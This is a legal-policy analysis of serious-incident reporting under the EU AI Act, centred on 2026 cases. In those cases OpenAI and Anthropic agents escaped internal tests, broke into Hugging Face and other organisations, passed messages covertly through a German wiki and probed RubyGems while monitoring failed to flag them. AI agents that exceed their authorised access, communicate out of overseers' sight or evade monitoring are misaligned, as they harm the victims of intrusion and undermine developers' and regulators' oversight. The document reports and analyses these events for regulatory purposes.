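Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but oddly it does not mention Article 55. So the Commission has no express power to order a provider to set up a procedure for tracking incidents, though it can fine a provider that lacks one. Christoph describes the Article 93 power as covering a provider's obligations generally, which may be what lawmakers intended but is wider than the text.

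Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. Article 101 has no lower tier, and its single maximum covers both of these failures and supplying incorrect or misleading information. Christoph puts 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. A fine of that size would hardly be proportionate for one late report, so it is mainly a warning to companies that might hide a grave incident or refuse to cooperate.

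### Staff

The AI Office has few staff to use these powers, and its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

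The unit's 36 people can probably read every incident report, because few companies make systemic-risk models. Checking the companies' claims takes much more work. A single evaluation can occupy several specialists, and the unit also has to assess new models that have not caused any incident. According to The Next Web, the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses access, but it still needs people who know what to test.

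### Incidents that providers do not report

A company may hide an incident, or may believe that it doesn't have to report it. The AI Office then depends on other sources, including the news. After an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

Employees often learn of problems before anyone else outside management. People who work for or with a provider have been able to report suspected breaches anonymously through the AI Office's online whistleblower tool since November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. The directive protects people from dismissal and other retaliation.

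One weakness of this protection is that it covers only reports of infringements, and a dangerous event is not always an infringement. An engineer who reveals a near miss that the company had no duty to report may have to rely on some other suspected breach to be protected. The Code goes further. It lists, among the signs of a healthy risk culture, not retaliating against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law. But this is only an example of good practice.

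The other weakness is that the directive takes effect through member states' own laws, while most of the leading developers are American. Those laws may be of little help to an engineer in California who is dismissed by a Californian employer. Anonymity is probably worth more to such an engineer than the legal protection.

Companies that build products on a model also have a right under Article 89 to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has infringed the Act, as long as they set out the facts and their reasons. A recruitment firm that told a model's provider about a harmful update and got no response could file such a complaint, but it might hesitate if its whole product depended on that provider.

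Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel's experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, even if no breach or harm has occurred. They must explain the facts and their reasons. The Panel can also ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its work from a provider. An alert could bring a near miss to the Office's attention, but the experts have to hear of it first, and the Commission can decide not to act on the alert.

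## The incidents of 2026 and the dispute over what had to be reported

Between spring and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems or used them uninvited. An agent is an AI program that works through a task without a person guiding each step. The incidents were the first real test of the reporting duty in Article 55.

| Incident | When it became public | Who made it public | What the AI Office received |
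|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 16 July (the breach) and 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Advance notice and an incident report |
| Anthropic and three organisations | 30 July | Anthropic | Advance notice |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | 4 September | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict; probably a report |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | 11 September | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

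### Hugging Face and the three organisations

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

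European Commission officials said on 31 July that the two companies had informed the Commission of both cases "bilaterally before they become public", Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies were due to send more information, and the officials left open whether they would "follow up more formally".

A briefing is not necessarily a report under Article 55. OpenAI seems to have filed such a report about Hugging Face. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) and Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an analysis for the think tank CEPA, both say it did. Without the report's date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether it met the Code of Practice's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. In Anthropic's case, the officials mentioned only a briefing, so it is unclear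 whether a formal report followed.

### The German wiki

For about two months, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another through a dormant German-language wiki for programmers. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published their findings on Friday 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

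News organisations disagree on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the AI Office. When journalists asked the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about it on 7 September, he replied, "We have indeed received an incident report," according to an AFP story that Deccan Chronicle published as *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). According to The Next Web, Reuters also took him to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the one involving the wiki.

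Both versions may come from the same remarks. Euractiv's sentence on the wiki links to its own earlier story about the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". According to Reuters, Regnier said this when he confirmed the filing. Euractiv attributes its information about RubyGems to a Commission spokesperson but names no source for its statement about the wiki. Regnier's quoted words don't identify which incident the report concerned, so Euractiv may have thought he meant the one on Hugging Face.

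AFP and Reuters are more likely to be right. Regnier was answering questions about the wiki, he added that the Commission was "looking into it", and two news agencies understood him the same way. Still, a one-line answer at a press briefing is weak evidence. The Commission could settle the matter by giving the date it received the report.

Regnier refused to give that date, which matters because Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything in public. If the report reached Brussels in early August, OpenAI can argue that it acted promptly once it understood what had happened, but it would find it hard to describe the report as "without undue delay" if it arrived only after the researchers had published.

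Hennis points out that the Commission did not say which provision OpenAI had filed under, so the company may have reported voluntarily rather than under a legal duty. Hennis suggests that it did so because it had just promised to disclose more, and a narrow reading of its legal duty would have seemed inconsistent with that promise.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

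A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't establish that, because the lack of a report is a breach only if the event was a serious incident. Even by the researchers' account, the agents were looking for a way to exploit a flaw. If the attempt caused no harm, it was a near miss, which providers do not have to report.

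Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the Hugging Face incident, the worst of its known incidents. That explanation is less convincing if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, which had no obvious victim. In that case, its reporting decisions would follow no clear legal standard.

### OpenAI's own reporting framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September, it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend. On 16 September, it announced an internal framework to speed up incident reporting and disclosed further cases of misalignment.

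A framework based on misalignment can cover events like the wiki, which probably fall outside the Act, because misalignment describes what a model does rather than the damage that follows. Before publication, The Next Web asked whether OpenAI would set a threshold for incidents that cause no damage. The framework's usefulness to the AI Office depends on the answer, because the Office already has a claim to reports of harmful incidents. However, OpenAI can change the framework at any time, and the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking a promise that goes further than the law.

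### What the Commission asked

The Commission sent formal questions in three rounds:

| Date | Recipients | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | More than 30 AI companies | Cybersecurity, safety and copyright, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Details of the breaches, and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU |
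| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and reports of models becoming harder to monitor |

The August requests came three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a "simple" request under EU competition law, but a model provider may not, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine it for failing to comply.

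MLex (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission did not name them, and its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers with whom it had been in close dialogue. A company's absence from the August round therefore doesn't mean that the Commission had no concerns about it.

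Virkkunen later said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation of models, and monitoring of how people use them. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). So the Commission was asking much of the industry about the weakness that the Hugging Face incident had exposed.

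By 9 October, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report in the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung. It asked because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises at length.

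In October, almost three months after the companies first briefed it, the AI Office was still asking whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. A provider can complete every item on the Code of Practice's list for incident reports without answering that question.

Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, writes that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It would have had little need to ask for the number if it had been confident that companies were reporting every incident.

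The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December, although some accounts describe these exchanges as one. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January.

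Bloomberg's sources mentioned a failure to assess risks during internal research as a possible ground for a case. In such a case, the Commission would not have to prove that either company missed a reporting deadline or that its incident met the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's announcement of its new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists "loss of control" and "cyber offence" among the large-scale risks that providers must address, and the summer's incidents involved both.

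The companies have some protection because the known events began before 2 August 2026, the earliest date on which the Commission could fine model providers. But if a provider owed a report and still had not sent it in September, the Commission could penalise the continued failure to report.

### The case that the Act does not apply

Whether the companies owed any reports depends first on whether Article 55 covers unreleased models. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, an analyst at the German think tank CEP, argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and Article 55 binds the providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test of a model it had not released.

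Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, takes the same view. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

Article 2(8) exempts the test itself, so OpenAI did not need to comply with the Act merely because it was evaluating an unreleased model. It is much less clear that the exemption still applies once the model is inside another company's systems, because it covers an activity, and breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the test OpenAI had designed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

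Article 2(8) also withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, with the aim of gathering data outside a laboratory, so an agent that escapes onto the internet by accident doesn't fit the definition.

Even if the exemption ends when a model escapes, another provision of the Act must still cover the model. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion is a bigger obstacle for the Commission than Article 2(8) because it applies to the model itself, regardless of what the model was doing at the time. An unreleased research model stays outside the definition even after it escapes, unless the Commission can show that the company had in effect placed it on the market.

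### The Commission's two theories

The Commission has offered two ways around this obstacle. The bolder one is that a model's escape can make the Act enforceable. Bot Mutiny reports that an official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

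This theory makes sense as policy but has little support in the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Scannell is right to call it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to some foreign companies because of effects in the EU, but it covers AI systems whose output people use there, which doesn't describe a break-in.

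The Commission's more cautious theory, which it gave to MLex, is that using a model inside a company, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market. It added that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 gives the theory some support, because it says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat internal use as a form of placing on the market if it is essential for that supply or affects people's rights.

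The theory is stronger when a developer relies every day on an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products, because the model is then arguably essential to those products. It is weaker when the developer only runs the model through a benchmark, since the developer is still finding out what the model can do. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction. On its reading, a model comes under the Act once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even internally, but experimentation before that point does not trigger the Act by itself.

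The Hugging Face incident began during an evaluation, which weakens the case that it had to be reported. The Commission could still argue that the process affected people's rights, for example if the agents reached personal data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty". Companies need to know within days of an incident whether they must report it, and a case-by-case assessment may take months.

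### The model that was already on sale

A better argument for applying Article 55 doesn't depend on either theory. OpenAI said that the agents ran on two models, one unreleased and one called GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released and was available in Europe, and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents.

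If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market when the incident happened, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing of the model, because the exemption covers only activity before release. Article 3(63) does not exclude the model either. Küsters's analysis mentions only the unreleased model, so it does not address this argument.

The definition of a serious incident covers indirect causes, so it would not be enough for OpenAI to reply that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. OpenAI would have to show that GPT-5.6 Sol made no real contribution to the breach.

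It could also reply that it was testing an altered version. According to Arnold and Llerena, the researchers had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. But those classifiers are additions to the model, and removing them does not create a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat the provider's later work on a model, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle, which starts with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities.

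The same approach could cover OpenAI's unreleased model. If it came from the same training run as a product already on sale, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market. OpenAI described it as an internal research model, which doesn't show whether it shared a training run with a product. The AI Office can find out by asking OpenAI how it trained the model.

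### What recital 115 adds

Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", which is evidence against the view that the reporting duty starts only when customers can use the model. Article 55(1)(b) is stronger evidence because it is binding. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Lawmakers would not have listed development separately if they had wanted to ignore everything before release.

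Neither passage removes the requirement that the model reach the market. Both can refer to the development of a model that is already on the market or is released later. Recital 115 therefore supports a duty to report incidents that happen while a provider is testing or improving a marketed model. It also gives the Commission a good argument that a provider who releases a model must then report incidents from its development. It can't extend the duty to a research model that is never released.

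The investigation that Bloomberg's sources described may be easier to defend in court than a case about a missing report, because the duty to assess risks expressly refers to development, while the duty to report serious incidents does so only through a recital. The Commission would still need to tie the duty to assess risks to a marketed model, most obviously GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the harm was serious enough

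Article 55 requires a report only if there was a serious incident, and the claim that there was one is the weakest part of the case that OpenAI had to report. Fischer and Presta note that the attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of the four harms in the definition. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

An infringement of fundamental rights is the most plausible of the four. Privacy and data protection are rights under the EU Charter, so an intrusion that exposed the personal data of Hugging Face's users might qualify. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents did not expose such data. The AI Office would have to establish whether the Hugging Face intrusion did.

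Bastians and Herbosch nonetheless conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and warn that later incidents may not be. Their conclusion is defensible, though more easily under the Code of Practice than under the Act. OpenAI signed the Code, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and a released model took part in a break-in at another company. Under the Act alone, the Commission would need to persuade a court either that one of the four harms occurred or that the definition is wider for models than its wording suggests.

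Their warning about future incidents is more convincing. Suppose a company that has not signed the Code tests a new research model, unrelated to any of its products, and the model breaks into a European company's computer systems without damaging or copying anything. The AI Office would have good reason to want to know, but the Commission would have no released model, no commitment under the Code and no obvious harm on which to base a duty to report.

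The other incidents of 2026 raise the same two issues to different degrees. The Anthropic case depends largely on whether the models involved were already on the market and on what they did inside the three organisations. The wiki and RubyGems events are harder to treat as serious incidents, even if the agents ran on released models, because nobody has shown that either event caused one of the four harms.

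Laws in the United States have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four categories in the definition require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

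Arnold and Llerena object that authorities can apply such tests only if they already know the facts that the report would supply. The objection also applies to the AI Act. Whether the agents at Hugging Face reached personal data, for example, may become clear only after an investigation that starts with a report.

### How to close the gap

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents that occur in tests before a model's release, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Guidance would be quick, and careful companies would probably follow it. But it can't change the definitions in Article 3, so a company willing to go to court could still refuse to report an incident with an unreleased model.

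GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act to make such reporting binding. Lagodinsky told MLex that an amendment would be necessary if the testing exemption turned out to cover models that escape.

Lawmakers could amend the Act to require a report when a model gains access to systems outside a test without permission, and otherwise leave the exemption for testing in place. Such events should be rare, so the burden on developers should be small. If they are common, the authorities have a greater need to know about them.

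### Who noticed the incidents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company had attributed the attack to an AI agent running on an unknown model. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could not have told the AI Office which provider to ask.

Two OpenAI staff members described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to Küsters, the company discovered the agents' unauthorised activity only after about two months, while looking into an unrelated outage. Until then it could not have reported the incident, however strict the deadline. The agents' written reasoning contained signs that some of them recognised they were doing something illegitimate, but OpenAI's monitoring had not picked these out from millions of records.

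The public learned of the wiki and RubyGems events from outside researchers. The Nightingale Collective's team reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The Next Web concludes that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office detected the activity on the wiki. But Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks, so the company had time to make it public before the researchers did. The delay was therefore at least partly a failure to disclose.

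The Code of Practice suggests that companies monitor public forums and software repositories, among other places. The researchers looked at RubyGems, which is a software repository, and at a wiki, which is much like a public forum. Hennis makes this point about the wiki. Nothing in the public record shows whether OpenAI was monitoring such sites at the time.

Outside researchers can't generally fill this gap for the AI Office. The wiki kept a public history of every edit, so anyone who looked could find the agents' messages. An agent that enters a company's private network leaves traces there that only the company can see. If the company misses them, or prefers not to admit the breach, the AI Office has to rely on the provider. Researchers are therefore likely to discover the most visible incidents, which are not necessarily the most serious.

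Late disclosure is not limited to the EU. Fischer and Presta describe two further cases:

- OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It then wrote to a general public inbox.
- Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

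OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to end. The short first report under the Code of Practice is meant to prevent this kind of delay. The Gemini case adds a complication, because the laboratory running the test may notice an incident first, while Article 55 places the reporting duty on the model's provider.

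When the members of the Scientific Panel met Virkkunen in October, they also warned her that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Euronews. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations argued that the strictest duties in the Act rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the means to check what companies say about themselves.

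Several of GovAI's other recommendations would make incidents easier to find and investigate. GovAI wants developers to make their agents identifiable, so that a victim like Hugging Face can quickly tell whose model has broken in. It also wants rules on which data developers must keep, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. OpenAI voluntarily allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI says the limited scope of such inquiries left important questions unanswered.

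## How reports pass between member states and the Commission

A provider's report goes to an authority in each country where the incident occurred or, for some systems and all systemic-risk models, to the AI Office. Other authorities may need the information too, for example where the same tool is on sale but nobody has noticed any harm yet. For sharing it, the AI Act relies on two databases that the EU built for ordinary products and adds several kinds of notice, most of which contain less than the full report.

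### From national authorities to the Commission

Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, "whether or not they have taken action on it". The notification must follow Article 20 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (2019/1020; consolidated version, European Union, 2024).

Under Article 20, an authority that recalls or bans a product because of a serious risk must notify the Commission if the reasons for the measure, or its effects, extend beyond the authority's own country. It must also tell the Commission about any voluntary measures that companies have taken against such a risk. These notices go through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, which appears in Article 20 under its old name, RAPEX.

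Suppose the French authorities find that a phone charger gives people electric shocks and order a recall. They enter the charger, its origin, the danger and the recall in Safety Gate. The Commission checks the notice and forwards it to the other member states, whose authorities look for the charger in shops in their own countries and tell the Commission what they have done.

Safety Gate is designed to carry alerts only for products that pose a serious risk. The think tank IISD describes a round of EU tests in which 38% of 652 products broke a safety rule, but only 11% posed a serious risk.

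### How well Safety Gate fits incident reports

The sensible reading of Article 73(11) is that it applies the procedure in Article 20 but not its conditions. If all the conditions applied to AI incidents, an authority would only have to notify the Commission once someone had acted against the system, and the words "whether or not they have taken action on it" in Article 73(11) would be pointless.

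Even so, the procedure requires the wrong information. A notice must include all available details, in particular the product's identity, its supply chain, the risk, and the nature and duration of any measure. If nobody has acted yet, there is no measure to describe. The list omits the sequence of events, the number of people harmed and the likely cause, which another authority would most want to know. An authority could attach the provider's whole report, since "all available details" is broad, but Article 73(11) only requires it to notify the Commission of the incident, so a summary would probably be enough.

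An incident report also comes earlier than a Safety Gate alert, which usually follows an authority's risk assessment. The report comes at the start of an inquiry, when the provider may only suspect that its system was at fault. Sharing that suspicion with 27 countries could harm a company whose product turns out to be safe, but waiting for the inquiry to end would conflict with the word "immediately". A notice clearly marked as unconfirmed would be a reasonable compromise.

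Trials in real-world conditions are the one clear source of compulsory reports today, but they fit even less well. A system in a trial is not yet on sale, so it cannot be recalled.

Safety Gate alerts typically concern dangers such as choking, burns and electric shocks, none of which a biased hiring tool causes. This problem is more practical than legal. The European Commission's *Article 34(4) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2021), a note to national officials, explains that a "serious risk" can also be a risk to other public interests that EU product law protects, and Article 79 of the AI Act expressly adds risks to fundamental rights.

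It is less clear whether other member states will see these notices. Article 20 refers to the rules of the old product safety directive, under which the Commission forwards notices to every country. If those rules apply in full, Article 73(11) shares incident reports more widely than any other provision of the AI Act. But Article 73(11) names only the Commission as the recipient, and the Commission might decide that a notice doesn't qualify for forwarding if the national authority has taken no measure on the incident.

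The European Commission's draft guidance does not settle how reports pass between member states and the Commission. Its entry on the Commission's role is a single unfinished line: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". The Commission apparently meant to warn other authorities but had not worked out how.

A notice to the Commission also may not reach the people who supervise AI. Different departments run Safety Gate, ICSMS (the EU's database of market surveillance cases) and the AI Office. These departments are all legally the Commission, and the Act does not require one to alert another.

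### ICSMS, the database of cases

The Information and Communication System on Market Surveillance (ICSMS) is open to the Commission, market surveillance authorities, customs and each country's liaison office for market surveillance. The AI Act applies the market surveillance regulation to AI systems as if they were products, so authorities must use ICSMS for AI too.

Under Article 34 of that regulation, an authority that has carried out an "in-depth check" of a product must enter:

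- the restrictions, withdrawals or recalls it has imposed
- its test reports
- corrective action by the company
- "readily available reports on injuries caused by the product"
- any objections from other member states
- certain failures by manufacturers and their representatives, if it knows of them

The provider's incident report is not on the list. The closest item, on injuries, might cover a report about a patient harmed by an AI system, but not one about discrimination.

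The duty also depends on the authority having checked the system. The European Commission's note interprets this broadly, with the rule of thumb that any check an authority would document individually in its own files should go into ICSMS, even if it found nothing wrong. If an authority only reads and files an incident report, it has not checked anything and doesn't have to create an entry. Article 73(11) is meant to cover these incidents, which have no follow-up.

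According to the note, the Commission originally proposed a wider rule, under which authorities would enter any non-compliance and "any possible risks not restricted to their territory". The Council added the condition of an in-depth check during the negotiations. According to the regulation's preamble, entering the data should not take more work than the check itself.

ICSMS also carries requests for help. If the Spanish authority can't get documents from a company in Munich, it can ask a German authority to obtain them. The German authority has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. It may refuse if the Spanish authority hasn't shown why it needs the information, or if the work would substantially impair its own activities. Unless the two agree on a language, the Spanish authority writes in Spanish and the German authority replies in German. A request can get an authority much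 more than a summary, but only if it already knows there is something to ask about.

### Notices to other member states

Article 79 of the AI Act provides a more direct route between countries. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach that isn't limited to its own country, it must inform the Commission and all other member states "without undue delay".

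These notices contain the results of the evaluation and the corrections the authority has demanded, but they don't have to include the incident report that started the inquiry. If the company fails to correct the system in time, the authority must restrict or withdraw it and send a second, more detailed notice that includes the company's arguments. The other countries must then share any measures they adopt and any further information they have about the breach.

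An Article 79 notice is more reliable than a raw incident report because an authority has examined the system, but it also arrives later. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's evaluation, and the company can then have up to 15 working days to make corrections. Evaluating a complex system could take months, during which the other member states may receive no information.

A system can also cause a serious incident without breaching the Act. Article 82 therefore requires a similar notice if an authority finds that a system complies but still presents a risk. For lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I, the procedures in the product's own safety law replace those in Article 79 if they offer equivalent protection.

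Under Article 74(7), the supervisors of certain banks should send the European Central Bank any relevant information without delay, which could include an incident with a credit scoring model. Article 74(11) allows authorities to propose joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in several countries. A joint investigation is probably the best way to pool full reports, but it is optional.

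### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

If a report concerns an infringement of fundamental rights, Article 73(7) requires the market surveillance authority to inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality body or a data protection authority. The duty arises as soon as the authority receives the report, even if it hasn't yet evaluated it.

Here too, a body that is informed about an incident doesn't necessarily receive the report. But under Article 77 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, rights bodies can now ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act, if they need it for their work. The authority must provide access without undue delay, in a machine-readable format, and must request the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents don't show whether someone's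 rights were infringed, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

An equality body can therefore know more about an incident than the market surveillance authority of a neighbouring country. The right of access under Article 77 covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. If a medical device misses skin cancers in patients with dark skin, the authority must tell the rights bodies about the infringement, but they may not be able to use Article 77 to demand the file.

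These arrangements are national. The French authority informs French rights bodies, and nothing requires it to inform the equality body in Italy.

### The AI Board and its market surveillance group

Article 65 gives the AI Board a standing group for market surveillance authorities. The group also serves as the "administrative cooperation group" for AI, a type of body that coordinates authorities in each product sector under EU law. Its tasks include agreeing on common methods, organising joint projects and identifying issues of shared interest.

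Neither the Board nor the group automatically receives incident reports. Members can describe cases to one another in detail, give anonymous examples or share nothing. According to Uuk, member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance, among other topics, at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026.

Under Article 66, the Board can issue recommendations on the evaluation of the Act, "including as regards the serious incident reports referred to in Article 73". It would need an overview of the reports to do this well, but no provision requires the Commission or national authorities to prepare one. Article 74(2) requires authorities to report to the Commission every year on the use of prohibited AI practices, and lawmakers could have added a summary of serious incidents to that requirement.

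### From the AI Office to member states

Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model decides whether it is "appropriate" to inform national authorities as well as the AI Office. If the provider informs only the AI Office, the Act does not require the Office to pass the report on.

The EU treaties require EU institutions and member states to cooperate sincerely. This duty is too general to require the AI Office to forward every report, although one could argue for such an obligation on that basis. Article 55 has no explicit requirement to share reports, whereas lawmakers included such requirements elsewhere in the AI Act when they wanted information shared. Article 75(1a), for example, requires the AI Office to inform the provider's country about incidents with the high-risk systems the Office supervises. Under Article 75a(7), the Office must also share what its outside experts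 and auditors learn from monitoring those systems.

The AI Office can still share a report voluntarily. It has good reason to, because a report about one faulty model may explain problems with many products that national authorities are investigating separately.

A national authority can also request information about the model underlying a high-risk system under Article 75(3), but only if it is investigating the system, has failed to get the information despite all appropriate efforts, and gives reasons. The AI Office then decides which information is relevant to whether the system complies with the Act, and supplies that. An authority can't use this route to ask whether a model has a history of incidents. The route is also of little use before the first high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

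Article 88 allows authorities to ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider if they need this for their work. Such a request might lead to a new investigation, but it doesn't entitle the authorities to see earlier reports.

In November 2026, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic which parts of the EU their incidents that year had affected. Without that information, the AI Office could hardly know which national authorities to warn.

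The AI Office shares some general analysis. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Office presented an overview of technological developments, including incidents, to the Advisory Forum. The Forum advises on the Act, and its members include companies and civil society groups. Such a briefing can alert people to a trend, but it does not give an authority the facts it needs to investigate a product.

There is another gap for the high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, because Article 75(1a) carries over paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 but not paragraph 11. The omission makes sense if paragraph 11 exists only to inform the Commission, which already has the report. But if notices under paragraph 11 also reach other member states through Safety Gate, those countries lose that information whenever the AI Office is the supervisor. Article 75(1d) helps only at a late stage, by requiring the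 Office to notify the relevant national authority before it bans, restricts or recalls a system in that country.

### What confidentiality rules allow

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations and security interests. However, Article 78(4) preserves authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An authority therefore can't cite a provider's trade secrets to withhold a notice that the Act requires, though it may leave out details that the recipient doesn't need.

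The rules are stricter for biometric, police, border and asylum systems. Suppose the Dutch authority confidentially tells its Belgian counterpart about a failure in a facial recognition system that the Dutch police use. If disclosure would endanger public and national security, the Belgian authority must consult the Dutch authority and the Dutch police before it reveals the information. The Act requires only consultation, so the police have no express veto.

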